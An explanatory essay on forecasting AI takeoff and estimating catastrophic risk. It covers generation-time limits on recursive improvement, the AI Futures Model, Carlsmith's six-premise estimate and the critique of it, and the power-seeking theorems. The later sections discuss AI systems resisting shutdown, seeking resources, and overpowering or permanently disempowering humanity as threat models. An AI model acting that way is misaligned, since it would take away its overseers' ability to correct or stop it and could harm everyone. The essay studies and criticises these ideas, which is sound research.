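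However, the results barely changed when Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their later simulation. They had already allowed for training time in the initial speed-up, so the addition affected only how quickly progress sped up or slowed down afterwards. In the version with retraining, the company uses some of its software improvements to shorten training runs instead of making AI more capable, which works only as long as training runs can keep getting shorter.

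### When growth can reach infinity

Ord examines the effect of the generation time, his term for the time one pass round the feedback loop takes. The continuous equation leaves it out, because in that equation every tiny improvement starts to help at once. In a real loop, a company has to design and train a system before using it to design the next.

If every pass takes the same time, only finitely many passes can happen before any given date. Each pass adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite, however large the gains become. For example, suppose each pass adds the square of the current capability. Under the continuous equation, capability would reach infinity at a finite date, but with passes of fixed length it only grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially.

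Singular growth therefore requires shorter and shorter passes. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive passes, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains in capability. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the lengths add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit:

A(t) is singular ⇔ ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ = ∞

Both conditions are necessary. If the first fails, only finitely many passes finish before any given date, and if the second fails, capability never rises above some finite level, even after infinitely many passes. Together they are sufficient, because infinitely many passes then finish by a finite date and raise capability past every finite level.

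A strong result on one condition can't make up for failing the other. If passes take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so growth can't be singular however large the gains are. If they take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their total length is about 1.64 years, and capability reaches infinity within that time even if each pass adds only one unit.

The doubling time of capability can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same, if each pass brings a larger gain. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 would be alarming, but capability would never become infinite if growth kept rising by ten points a month. Ord concludes that we should by default expect growth that is faster than exponential but not singular, which is a narrow special case in the continuous equations.

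### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example of shrinking generation times. In Ord's simplified version, computer chips double in speed after two years, and AI researchers running on those chips do all the work of improving them. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

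Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because the factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings happen on the same dates as before.

| Doubling | Speed compared with the start | Date without a floor | Date with a 3-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 4 | 36 months | 36 months |
| 3rd | 8 | 42 months | 42 months |
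| 4th | 16 | 45 months | 45 months |
| 5th | 32 | 46.5 months | 48 months |
| 10th | 1,024 | just under 48 months | 63 months |
| 20th | about 1 million | just under 48 months | 93 months |

With the floor, speed at the end of year four is 32 times its starting value instead of infinite. From the fourth doubling on, growth is exponential, at 16-fold a year. Growth is the same in both cases for the first 45 months, so people living through that period could not tell from the growth record alone which case they were in.

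Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and would fall faster as AI joined the community of computer scientists. Growth in his model becomes infinite after 4.6, 11.1 or 21.5 years, depending on annual spending on AI. He took this as a sign that the equations would break down before then. In the middle case, he still thought the effective size of the scientific community would grow at least 100-fold within about eleven years, and he compared the result to a century of inventions arriving in a single year.

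Ord thinks the generation time very likely has some minimum. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but that is a small part of AI development and the gains would soon run out. Better methods for the main training run take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Once the generation time stopped falling, growth would be a fast exponential if each generation improved capability by a constant percentage, and linear if each added a constant amount. Neither would necessarily be safe, because an AI that made research ten times as fast, and never sped it up further, would still produce a decade of progress every year.

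### Why more researchers may not shorten each round

A company with millions of AI researchers might hope to shorten each round by doing more of the work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual equations overstate how much this would help, because they put no limit on how much research can happen at once. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times in a row.

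Better tools can relax this limit. An accurate simulation of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents does something similar for AI research. Trammell therefore treats the ability to divide up research as another input that has to improve. If this ability grows at least as fast as research effort, the usual prediction of an explosion is unchanged. If it grows more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it grows more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without producing endless acceleration.

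AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share code and experimental records without years of training. But copies of the same AI tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Nobody has measured how quickly the ability to use more AI researchers at once is improving, so it isn't clear whether easier coordination will outweigh the shared mistakes.

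### Where an explosion could stop

Even a very fast explosion has to end somewhere. People sometimes assume that it would end only at perfect intelligence, but Ord lists several lower ceilings:

- Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict every chaotic system.
- Intelligence may depend on resources, and our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars.
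- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm.
- The available training data may lack information that some skills require, such as knowledge people can't easily put into words.
- The process could stall before any of these limits because of weaknesses in the AI that started it.

Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and an AI could stop improving while still far from all-knowing. Davidson and Houlden's range for the distance to the limits mostly concerns better algorithms and data for a fixed stock of chips. Progress could stall well before the low end of their range because of the AI it started from.

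A ceiling also affects the shape of growth. Ord describes a plausible sequence that starts with exponential growth at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again but much faster, and it levels off near the ceiling. Equations for faster-than-exponential growth might fit the second stage well but be badly wrong about the third.

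### Delay and harder problems in one model

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines delay with research problems that get harder near a ceiling. The central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the number of people each infected person goes on to infect:

reproduction number = χa / σ

The letter a stands for how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment in the next system. σ is the rate at which research gets harder as AI improves, not the elasticity of substitution. If the value calculated from these terms is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, while below 1 its effect fades.

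If a company doubles its research effort, progress speeds up but the reproduction number in this model stays the same, because the company also reaches the harder problems sooner. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that AI progress has become self-sustaining. Slow progress isn't evidence against it either, because of the delay. If τ is the time before an improvement returns as better research, the effect of a small improvement can grow at a rate of at most

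ln(reproduction number) / τ

If τ is six months, the effect takes at least six months to double with a reproduction number of 2, and at least 3.6 years with a reproduction number of 1.1. In the slower case, the growth would be barely noticeable at first.

Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback with a six-month delay. Human-level AI is halfway to the ceiling in these simulations, and superintelligence is 80 per cent of the way.

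| Strength of feedback, a | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These figures are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts that pointed to about 2050, and the 72 years follows from where he put the two levels and how quickly he made research get harder. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ. The simulations do show how the effects of feedback could be spread over time. Raising a from 0 to 3 roughly halves the wait for human-level AI but cuts the following interval by more than 80 per cent, so two people who nearly agree about the first date could disagree widely about the second.

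Even the weakest feedback, with a at 0.5, brings superintelligence about 22 years earlier than no feedback, although the reproduction number never reaches 1. When a is 3, the reproduction number rises above 1 but falls below it again before AI reaches human level. A new research approach could raise the ceiling, make problems easier again and start another period of acceleration.

Companies also learn from one another. Burtsev calculates a reproduction number for a whole group of companies, much as Davidson and his co-authors calculated the dominant eigenvalue for linked research sectors. The group's number can be above 1 even if no single company's is. A regulator that checked each company separately could therefore miss acceleration in the industry as a whole.

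### What laboratories could report

AI companies could report their generation times fairly easily, because they know when they began work on a model, when training finished and when their researchers started using it. Ord suggests that governments might require them to report these times, and he particularly wants figures for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows. Public release dates are a poor substitute, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

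Companies could also estimate χ from their records by checking how many of the improvements that AI proposes end up in the next model and how much they contribute. They could estimate how fast research is getting harder by comparing the staff time and compute needed for similar gains in successive models, though they would have to adjust for the help they get from AI. The value of a is harder to measure because a company must know how productive the same researchers would have been with an older model. It could estimate this by giving the newest model to randomly chosen teams first.

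Trammell proposes testing the limits on parallel work by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. The experimenters would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and check whether better coordination tools change that size.

A record of past generation times could show whether they are still falling and which step of development takes up most of the time that remains. It could not prove that growth will be singular, because Ord's conditions also concern all future passes. Laboratories also cannot report the distance to the ceiling.

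## How the AI Futures Model combines the parts

A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive has to combine the trend in automation, the feedback equation and the limits on it, because each affects the others. For instance, faster coding helps little if experiments have to wait for chips, and extra chips help more if somebody chooses good experiments to run on them. The AI Futures Project built a simple simulation that attempts this for the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, and replaced it with a much more detailed one that December.

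### The takeoff forecast for AI 2027

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) started from the scenario's date for a superhuman coder, March 2027. They estimated how long a company would then need to reach superintelligence through better software alone, with no increase in training compute. For each gap between milestones, they guessed how long human researchers would take without AI, and divided that by how much AI would speed up the work.

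| Milestone | Speed-up of software progress | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% range) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1 million) | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

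The next milestone would take 19 years of research at the human pace. In the simulation, this takes about four months, because the speed-up rises from 25 times towards 250 along the way. At a constant 25 times, it would take nine months.

The speed-up of 5 came from an argument about bottlenecks. A superhuman coder might write code 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The speed-up of 25 came mainly from surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations. For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. They gave a 30 per cent chance that closing the gap would require a scientific advance, which they thought would take human researchers about five years.

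The last human-only time has an 80 per cent range of 2.4 to a million years, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. A disclaimer added in December 2025 states that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### From coding to experiments

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the separate gaps with one set of equations covering the period from the present until AI approaches the limits of intelligence. The forecaster enters the leading company's projected staff and computing power for each year. Fixed shares of the computing power go to training, experiments and running AI coders.

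The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The forecaster has to estimate how much effective compute that takes. In the December version, this means extending METR's time-horizon trend to whatever length seems sufficient. The share of coding tasks that AI can do then follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve has to match AI's present usefulness to programmers and reach 100 per cent at the Automated Coder. By default it would level off at 105 per cent, because a curve that levelled off at exactly 100 would always leave a few tasks to people.

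The model treats coding tasks as strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of one third. If AI can do 90 per cent of them, even unlimited AI labour raises coding output only about 32-fold, because people still have to do the rest. The model then takes roughly the square root of coding labour, to allow for the difficulty of dividing up work, so a 32-fold increase counts as less than a sixfold one.

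Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many useful experiments the company can run:

X = (w E^(0.65ρ) + (1 − w) L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ)

Here X is the rate of experiments, E is the compute available for them, L is coding labour and w is the weight on compute. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns to each input. The median value of ρ is about −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.87. Compute and labour are therefore weak complements, so extra coding labour alone can speed up research only up to a ceiling. The model's 90 per cent range for that ceiling is a twofold to 201-fold speed-up.

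The last step is a version of the Jones equation in which research effort is the rate of experiments multiplied by research taste, T:

Ȧ = T X A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency as before. When it rises, effective compute rises too, so AI can do more coding tasks, and the cycle continues.

The median guess in the AI Futures Model was that AI at the leading companies was already as useful as having 1.6 times as many software engineers. The square root of 1.6 is about 1.26, and the shortage of experiment compute reduced the gain further. With Lifland's median parameters, software progress was only about 1.1 times as fast as without AI. The *AI 2027* models had assumed larger early gains, which is one of the main reasons the new model's dates were later.

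### Research taste

In the second stage, AI also gets better at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The model measures this skill as "taste", with the median human researcher at 1. In Lifland's median case, the best of a thousand researchers has a taste of 3.7, meaning they get 3.7 times as much out of the same experiments as the median researcher. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of human standard deviations each time effective compute doubles.

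T is the company's average taste after AI replaces everyone whose taste is worse than its own. T therefore rises slowly at first. An AI with the median researcher's taste would raise T by about 12 per cent, mostly by improving on the weakest people's choices. An AI with the taste of the best researcher in a thousand would multiply T by about 3.4. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches the best human's.

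Using an average probably undervalues the best researchers, who often decide what everyone else works on. Taste may also be hard to separate from experiments. People acquire it largely by seeing which experiments work, and some of what they learn goes out of date as the field changes. If the same is true of AI, a shortage of experiment compute would slow the growth of T as well as X.

The main parameters of the first two stages have quite different kinds of support:

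| Quantity | December 2025 setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present doubling time of time horizons | 5.5 months | METR's measurements, plus judgement about which part of the trend to trust |
| Time horizon of an Automated Coder | 3 years (Kokotajlo) or 125 years (Lifland) | Judgement |
| Present value of AI to programmers | 1.6 times as many engineers | Judgement from conflicting evidence |
| Speed-up from unlimited coding labour | 2 to 201 times | Thought experiment |
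| Best researcher's taste compared with the median | 3.7 times | Judgement, with a survey of 12 people |
| Growth of AI's taste | Varies by author | How fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures |

Only the first row directly measures the quantity the model uses. The last row uses real data, but on other skills, so its estimate depends on research taste improving at a similar pace.

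### Acceleration through taste alone

In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the company's experiment compute increasingly limits the benefit of additional coding. The fastest takeoffs usually depend on a "taste-only singularity." Despite the name, this requires only that each doubling be faster than the last without better coding or more compute. The test for it leaves out the limits of intelligence.

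Suppose taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles once. With compute and coding fixed, T grows in proportion to A^m, so the feedback equation becomes

Ȧ = constant × A^(1−β+m)

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, that is, if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The ratio m/β corresponds to r in models of automated research labour. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

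Lifland's median values were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling would take about 20 per cent longer than the last. But his ranges were wide, and doublings got faster in 38 per cent of the simulations. In 17 per cent, doubling times shrank at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* forecast, where each doubling took about 70 per cent as long as the one before.

A small disagreement about taste is enough to change the result. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project listed the taste parameters of its three forecasters. Lifland had raised his, Kokotajlo had left his unchanged, and Halstead was giving his for the first time. The table shows the formula's results for these parameters, with β kept at Lifland's December value, which the others may not share. In the formula, m is proportional to how fast AI's taste improves and to the logarithm of the best researcher's advantage.

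| Forecaster | Speed of AI's improvement in taste | Best researcher compared with the median | m | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

Lifland and Kokotajlo assume the same advantage for the best researcher, but progress driven by research taste alone would accelerate with Kokotajlo's settings and slow down with Lifland's.

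### From the model's output to the authors' forecasts

Superintelligence can still arrive fairly soon without a taste-only singularity, because the company keeps adding chips. The median simulation with Lifland's December parameters took five years to go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. The model defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. That puts it about nine standard deviations above the median, with a taste of around 50. Nobody has observed a researcher like that, so the model extends a curve fitted to people far beyond the human range. The AI Futures Model also describes its step from research ability to general ability as very rough.

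Lifland's overall forecast was for a faster takeoff than his simulations produced. He raised the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year from 26 to 30 per cent, and within three years from 43 to 60 per cent. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and manufacturing chips, its effect on the rest of the economy, and the possibility that a company with an enormous AI workforce would choose research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo also shifted some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones.

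Lifland adjusted the date of the Automated Coder in the opposite direction, from late 2030 to mid-2032, because he was worried about data shortages and mistakes he had not yet found. His overall 80 per cent range was mid-2027 to 2085. Both adjustments are reasonable but large, and no equation determines their size.

### Adding the training run

In the December version, better algorithms immediately made the leading company's AI more capable. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a simulation of the company's training runs, so the company has to train a model with the new algorithms before it benefits from them. This adds a delay to the feedback loop, similar to Ord's generation time. Very fast takeoffs become rarer because only a few training runs fit into a few months.

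The change made takeoff somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameters. Unlike Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the December version had not otherwise accounted for training time. The new version can also estimate the effects of policies that restrict compute for AI development.

The authors suspect they have overlooked other delays of this kind. Halstead therefore required at least six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything in a quarter of his simulations. To allow for automated chip research, he also gave each simulation a maximum length, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no maximum. These are rough corrections for missing parts of the model, and they mostly affect the shortest and longest takeoffs.

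### One structure, different dates

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's simulations had a median date of 2029 for the Automated Coder, while Lifland's had late 2030. Both assumed a present doubling time of 5.5 months. One large difference was the time horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need, which was 3 years for Kokotajlo and 125 years for Lifland. Going from 3 to 125 years takes about 5.4 more doublings, which would add two and a half years at a constant pace but adds less in the model, where the doublings get shorter.

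That shortening matters even more than the required horizon. When Kokotajlo removed it and kept his other parameters, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. But with a doubling time of about four months, he got 2030 even without shortening. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that the shortening parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter's value.

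A later Automated Coder also leads to a slower takeoff. In the model, getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence can take 2.7 years if each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last, but more than four years if all the doublings take the same time. The change in doubling time has little direct effect on this later stage. It slows takeoff by delaying the Automated Coder, because the model assumes that computing power grows more and more slowly after 2030, and a company that automates coding later therefore gets less help from new chips during takeoff.

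By April 2026, the AI Futures Project had shortened its estimates of the present doubling time to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland. In August, their overall median dates for the Automated Coder were still more than two years apart.

### GATE and the wider economy

The company's computing power is an input to the AI Futures Model, so faster automation can't bring in more investment unless the forecaster changes the figures by hand. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates investment itself. GATE is an integrated assessment model, a type of simulation that climate researchers use to link physical processes to the economy. It tracks economic output, consumption, investment and the share of work that AI automates, and divides computing power between training AI and running it.

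In GATE, research on chips and software makes computing cheaper and algorithms more efficient. AI can then take over more work, which raises output. GATE therefore includes some of the feedback that Lifland had to allow for by adjusting his forecast. Adjustment costs slow this feedback, because building chip factories and other equipment very quickly costs more than building them gradually.

But GATE bases its estimate of the training compute needed for full automation on the same kind of comparison with the brain as Cotra's report, so Yudkowsky's objection to that comparison applies here too. With its median parameters, GATE puts AI that can do almost everything people can in 2034. GATE doesn't claim to describe progress after full automation well, and that is the period the AI Futures Model covers in most detail. The two models' dates are also for different milestones, so we can't infer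 much from their rough agreement.

### What explicit equations are worth

The AI Futures Project says the AI Futures Model makes its reasoning visible and lets people who disagree with its guesses enter their own. It also finds that building a model helps it see which arguments matter most. Epoch AI makes a similar case for GATE, hoping that explicit assumptions will make debate more transparent. The AI Futures Project admits that only some of its model's parameters come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

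The AI Futures Model's revisions are good evidence that writing the equations down helps to find mistakes. With Lifland's median parameters, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Model attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model implicitly assumed that better algorithms never get harder to find, which its developers hadn't noticed. A forecaster relying on intuition alone could easily make the same assumption and never discover it.

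The authors say that changes to the model in the same revision moved their forecasts more than new evidence about AI did, which shows how fragile the dates were. Kokotajlo had a strong feeling that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he moved his forecast later mainly because of the model, even though many of the numbers in it were his own guesses. He added that he trusted the model less for takeoff than for timelines.

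Kwa tried to find out how much of the complexity was necessary. His alternative has eight parameters instead of 33 and took about 15 hours to build and write up. It leaves out time horizons and research taste, and assumes that AI never automates the last few tasks. If AI can do a share f of AI research, it multiplies effective human labour by 1/(1 − f), which is 2 at 50 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. His median date for 99 per cent automation is 2032. The result depends most on β and on how much better AI has to get to automate more of the remaining work.

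Kwa concludes that the larger model's dates are fairly robust to simplification. His simpler version is some evidence that the dates don't depend on the details of time horizons or taste. But he based it on the larger model and calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses", so it doesn't independently support the numbers. It also can't test the takeoff forecasts, which depend heavily on taste. Kwa doubts that anyone can test such a model on the past, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

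Critics are therefore largely right that the forecasts still depend mostly on judgement, especially for takeoff. Lifland's 38 per cent is a share of simulations, with inputs drawn from ranges he chose, so running more of them would only measure his beliefs more precisely. The model improves on a bare opinion because people can replace its guesses one at a time. Lifland raised his taste parameters in August because of a forthcoming test by P-Zero Research, an AI evaluation group. The test's preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

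## Estimating the probability of catastrophe

A takeoff model estimates when superintelligence might arrive and how quickly, but not whether the result would be disastrous. For that, we also need to estimate what the AI would try to do and whether people could stop it. We have much less data on either question than on the speed of progress.

### Six premises multiplied together

The best-known attempt is a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that by 2070, AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, whether or not everyone dies. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

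| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power over people would let it do | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that would, but still looks worth deploying | 40% | 21% |
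| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the resulting 5 per cent "highly-unstable" and subjective. In May 2022 he wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on the product. Adding 15 percentage points to each of the first five gives about 17 per cent, and subtracting 15 gives about 1 per cent. It is hard to say confidently whether the third premise's probability should be 40 per cent or 55, so the method is poor at distinguishing a 1 per cent risk from a 17 per cent risk.

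The result can also look different when stated as the probability that catastrophe won't happen. In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader pointed out that a 5 per cent chance of disaster means being 95 per cent confident that there won't be one, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence".

### Do long chains of premises mislead?

Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't estimate probabilities this way at all. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages that must all happen, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a small product almost regardless of the subject. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance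 at each, which made the overall chance at most 2 per cent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent.

Silver multiplied correctly, but his probabilities for the later stages were probably wrong. He should have estimated them by assuming that Trump had already passed four stages and was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had thought. People find it hard to revise their beliefs that much for something they are only imagining.

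An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that a disaster requires three things to go wrong. Each has a 90 per cent chance of going wrong if the problem is hard and a 30 per cent chance if it is easy, so each has a 60 per cent chance overall. Multiplying the three 60 per cent chances gives a 22 per cent chance of disaster. The correct answer is 38 per cent, because the three failures tend to happen together. A forecaster would get this answer by estimating the chance of each failure given that the earlier ones had happened, and then multiplying the results, which are 60, 75 and 84 per cent.

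Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, applied this criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He preferred a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which has three premises: the systems become possible by 2070, safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones cause a catastrophe. Soares gave these probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent.

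He also recommended breaking down survival in the same way as catastrophe. If three things each have a 50 per cent chance of going right, the chance of catastrophe is 87.5 per cent when survival requires all three to go right, but 12.5 per cent when catastrophe requires all three to go wrong. Carlsmith replied that survival might not require everything on such a list. For example, researchers who weren't especially competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which someone lists many routes to an event, slightly overestimates the probability of each, and ends up with a total that is much too high.

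In his reply to readers of the draft, Carlsmith accepted that long chains of premises raise questions, but thought that refusing to break a claim down can hide how much must be true for it to hold. I.J. Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion is an example.

The length of the chain doesn't explain most of this disagreement, because Carlsmith's three-premise version also gives about 5 per cent. Soares gives the first premise, that advanced AI systems become possible by 2070, 85 per cent where Carlsmith gave 65, but this explains little of the gap. Even if we assume that premise is true, Carlsmith's original figures imply an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe and Soares's 90 per cent.

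Much of the remaining difference between Soares and Carlsmith concerns how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Soares thinks a system able to think deeply enough could overpower everyone else, perhaps by designing microscopic machines. He also expects ability to arrive in jumps, because a design that is 90 per cent finished doesn't produce a machine with 90 per cent of the effect. Carlsmith answered that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and that it took years of improvements before one could cross the Atlantic. He also gave some weight to the possibility that safety is fairly easy and that AI systems "just do what you train them to do". Soares thinks making a system reliably defer to people would take a far better understanding of how AI works internally.

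### Networks and fault trees

A network can represent connections between premises that a chain leaves the forecaster to work out. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), whose report Sam Clarke, Ben Cottier and colleagues published in 2022, mapped the main uncertainties in the debate and how they affect one another. The map covers the routes to advanced AI, the speed of takeoff, whether trained systems develop goals of their own, and whether safety research succeeds. If a forecaster changes their mind about takeoff speed, for example, several later parts of the map can change too.

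The project built its map in software that can take probabilities, but the report did not produce an overall estimate of the risk. Filling in such a network is a lot of work, because a yes-or-no question that depends on five other yes-or-no questions needs 32 probabilities, one for every combination of answers, and most of those combinations are situations nobody has seen. This may be why few people have followed the project's example. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), researchers still mostly express their uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk through discussion and scenarios instead of explicit probabilities.

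Engineers use a related method, fault tree analysis, to estimate the risk of accidents such as damage to a nuclear reactor's core. They start from the accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Some branches require every failure on them to happen, while others require only one. A fault tree can therefore include both the long chains that worry Yudkowsky and the alternative routes that such chains leave out.

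Estimating the probability of catastrophe is difficult because failures may have a common cause. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 100 and fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If they are copies of the same AI model and miss the same attacks, one in 100 does. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) identifies better methods for finding such correlated failures as the most important need, and also calls for better ways to elicit and challenge assessors' initial probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) adds that asking experts may be the only option for rare and severe risks, but that researchers have barely explored how well this works for advanced AI.

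The most developed recent models cover narrower dangers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine kinds of AI-assisted attack and estimates the yearly harm from each at three levels of AI capability. It represents experts' uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, and in almost every case the range of possible harm widens as AI becomes more capable. These estimates can start from records of the harm done by past cyberattacks, whereas an estimate of AI takeover has no such record and concerns systems far more capable than any that exist.

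### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to replace judgement about Carlsmith's third and fourth premises with mathematics. They start from instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as resources and staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. An AI might therefore seek them whatever its ultimate goal is.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an early formal version in 2015. Their model divides the world into regions, and the agent cares about what happens in only some of them. Suppose it doesn't care about a forest, that clearing the forest takes one unit of resources and yields ten, and that it can use the extra nine in a region it does care about. Its best plan is to clear the forest. This result depends on the assumptions that the agent is completely indifferent to the forest and that clearing it takes few resources. If other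 agents defended the forest so well that clearing it took more than ten units, the best plan would be to leave it alone.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and criticises. They define the power an agent has in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect over time if it starts from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. An agent therefore has a lot of power if it is well placed to achieve many different goals.

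They prove that a state with more options gives at least as much power as one with fewer, under most ways of rearranging the rewards among states. Suppose a very patient agent can stay for ever in any one of 100 states, and that in one of them the agent is switched off. If we assign 100 different rewards to these states in every possible order, the switched-off state has the highest reward in only 1 per cent of the orders, so the best policy avoids it in the other 99 per cent.

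The 99 per cent figure is a share of the possible rearrangements of rewards. It isn't the probability that a trained AI will resist shutdown, because developers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling rewards. Thorstad illustrates the problem by replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and there are 99 others, the best policy enters Dreamland in 91 per cent of the rearrangements. If the counting argument were a sound guide to behaviour, engineers could make AI safe by giving it more ways to do nothing. But if an intelligent agent would treat all those states as much the same, we can't predict much about its behaviour from how many there are.

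Thorstad also points out that a catastrophe requires more than a preference for keeping options open. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks, because he cares about other things. The argument works only if AI systems want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their results extend to taking resources from other agents.

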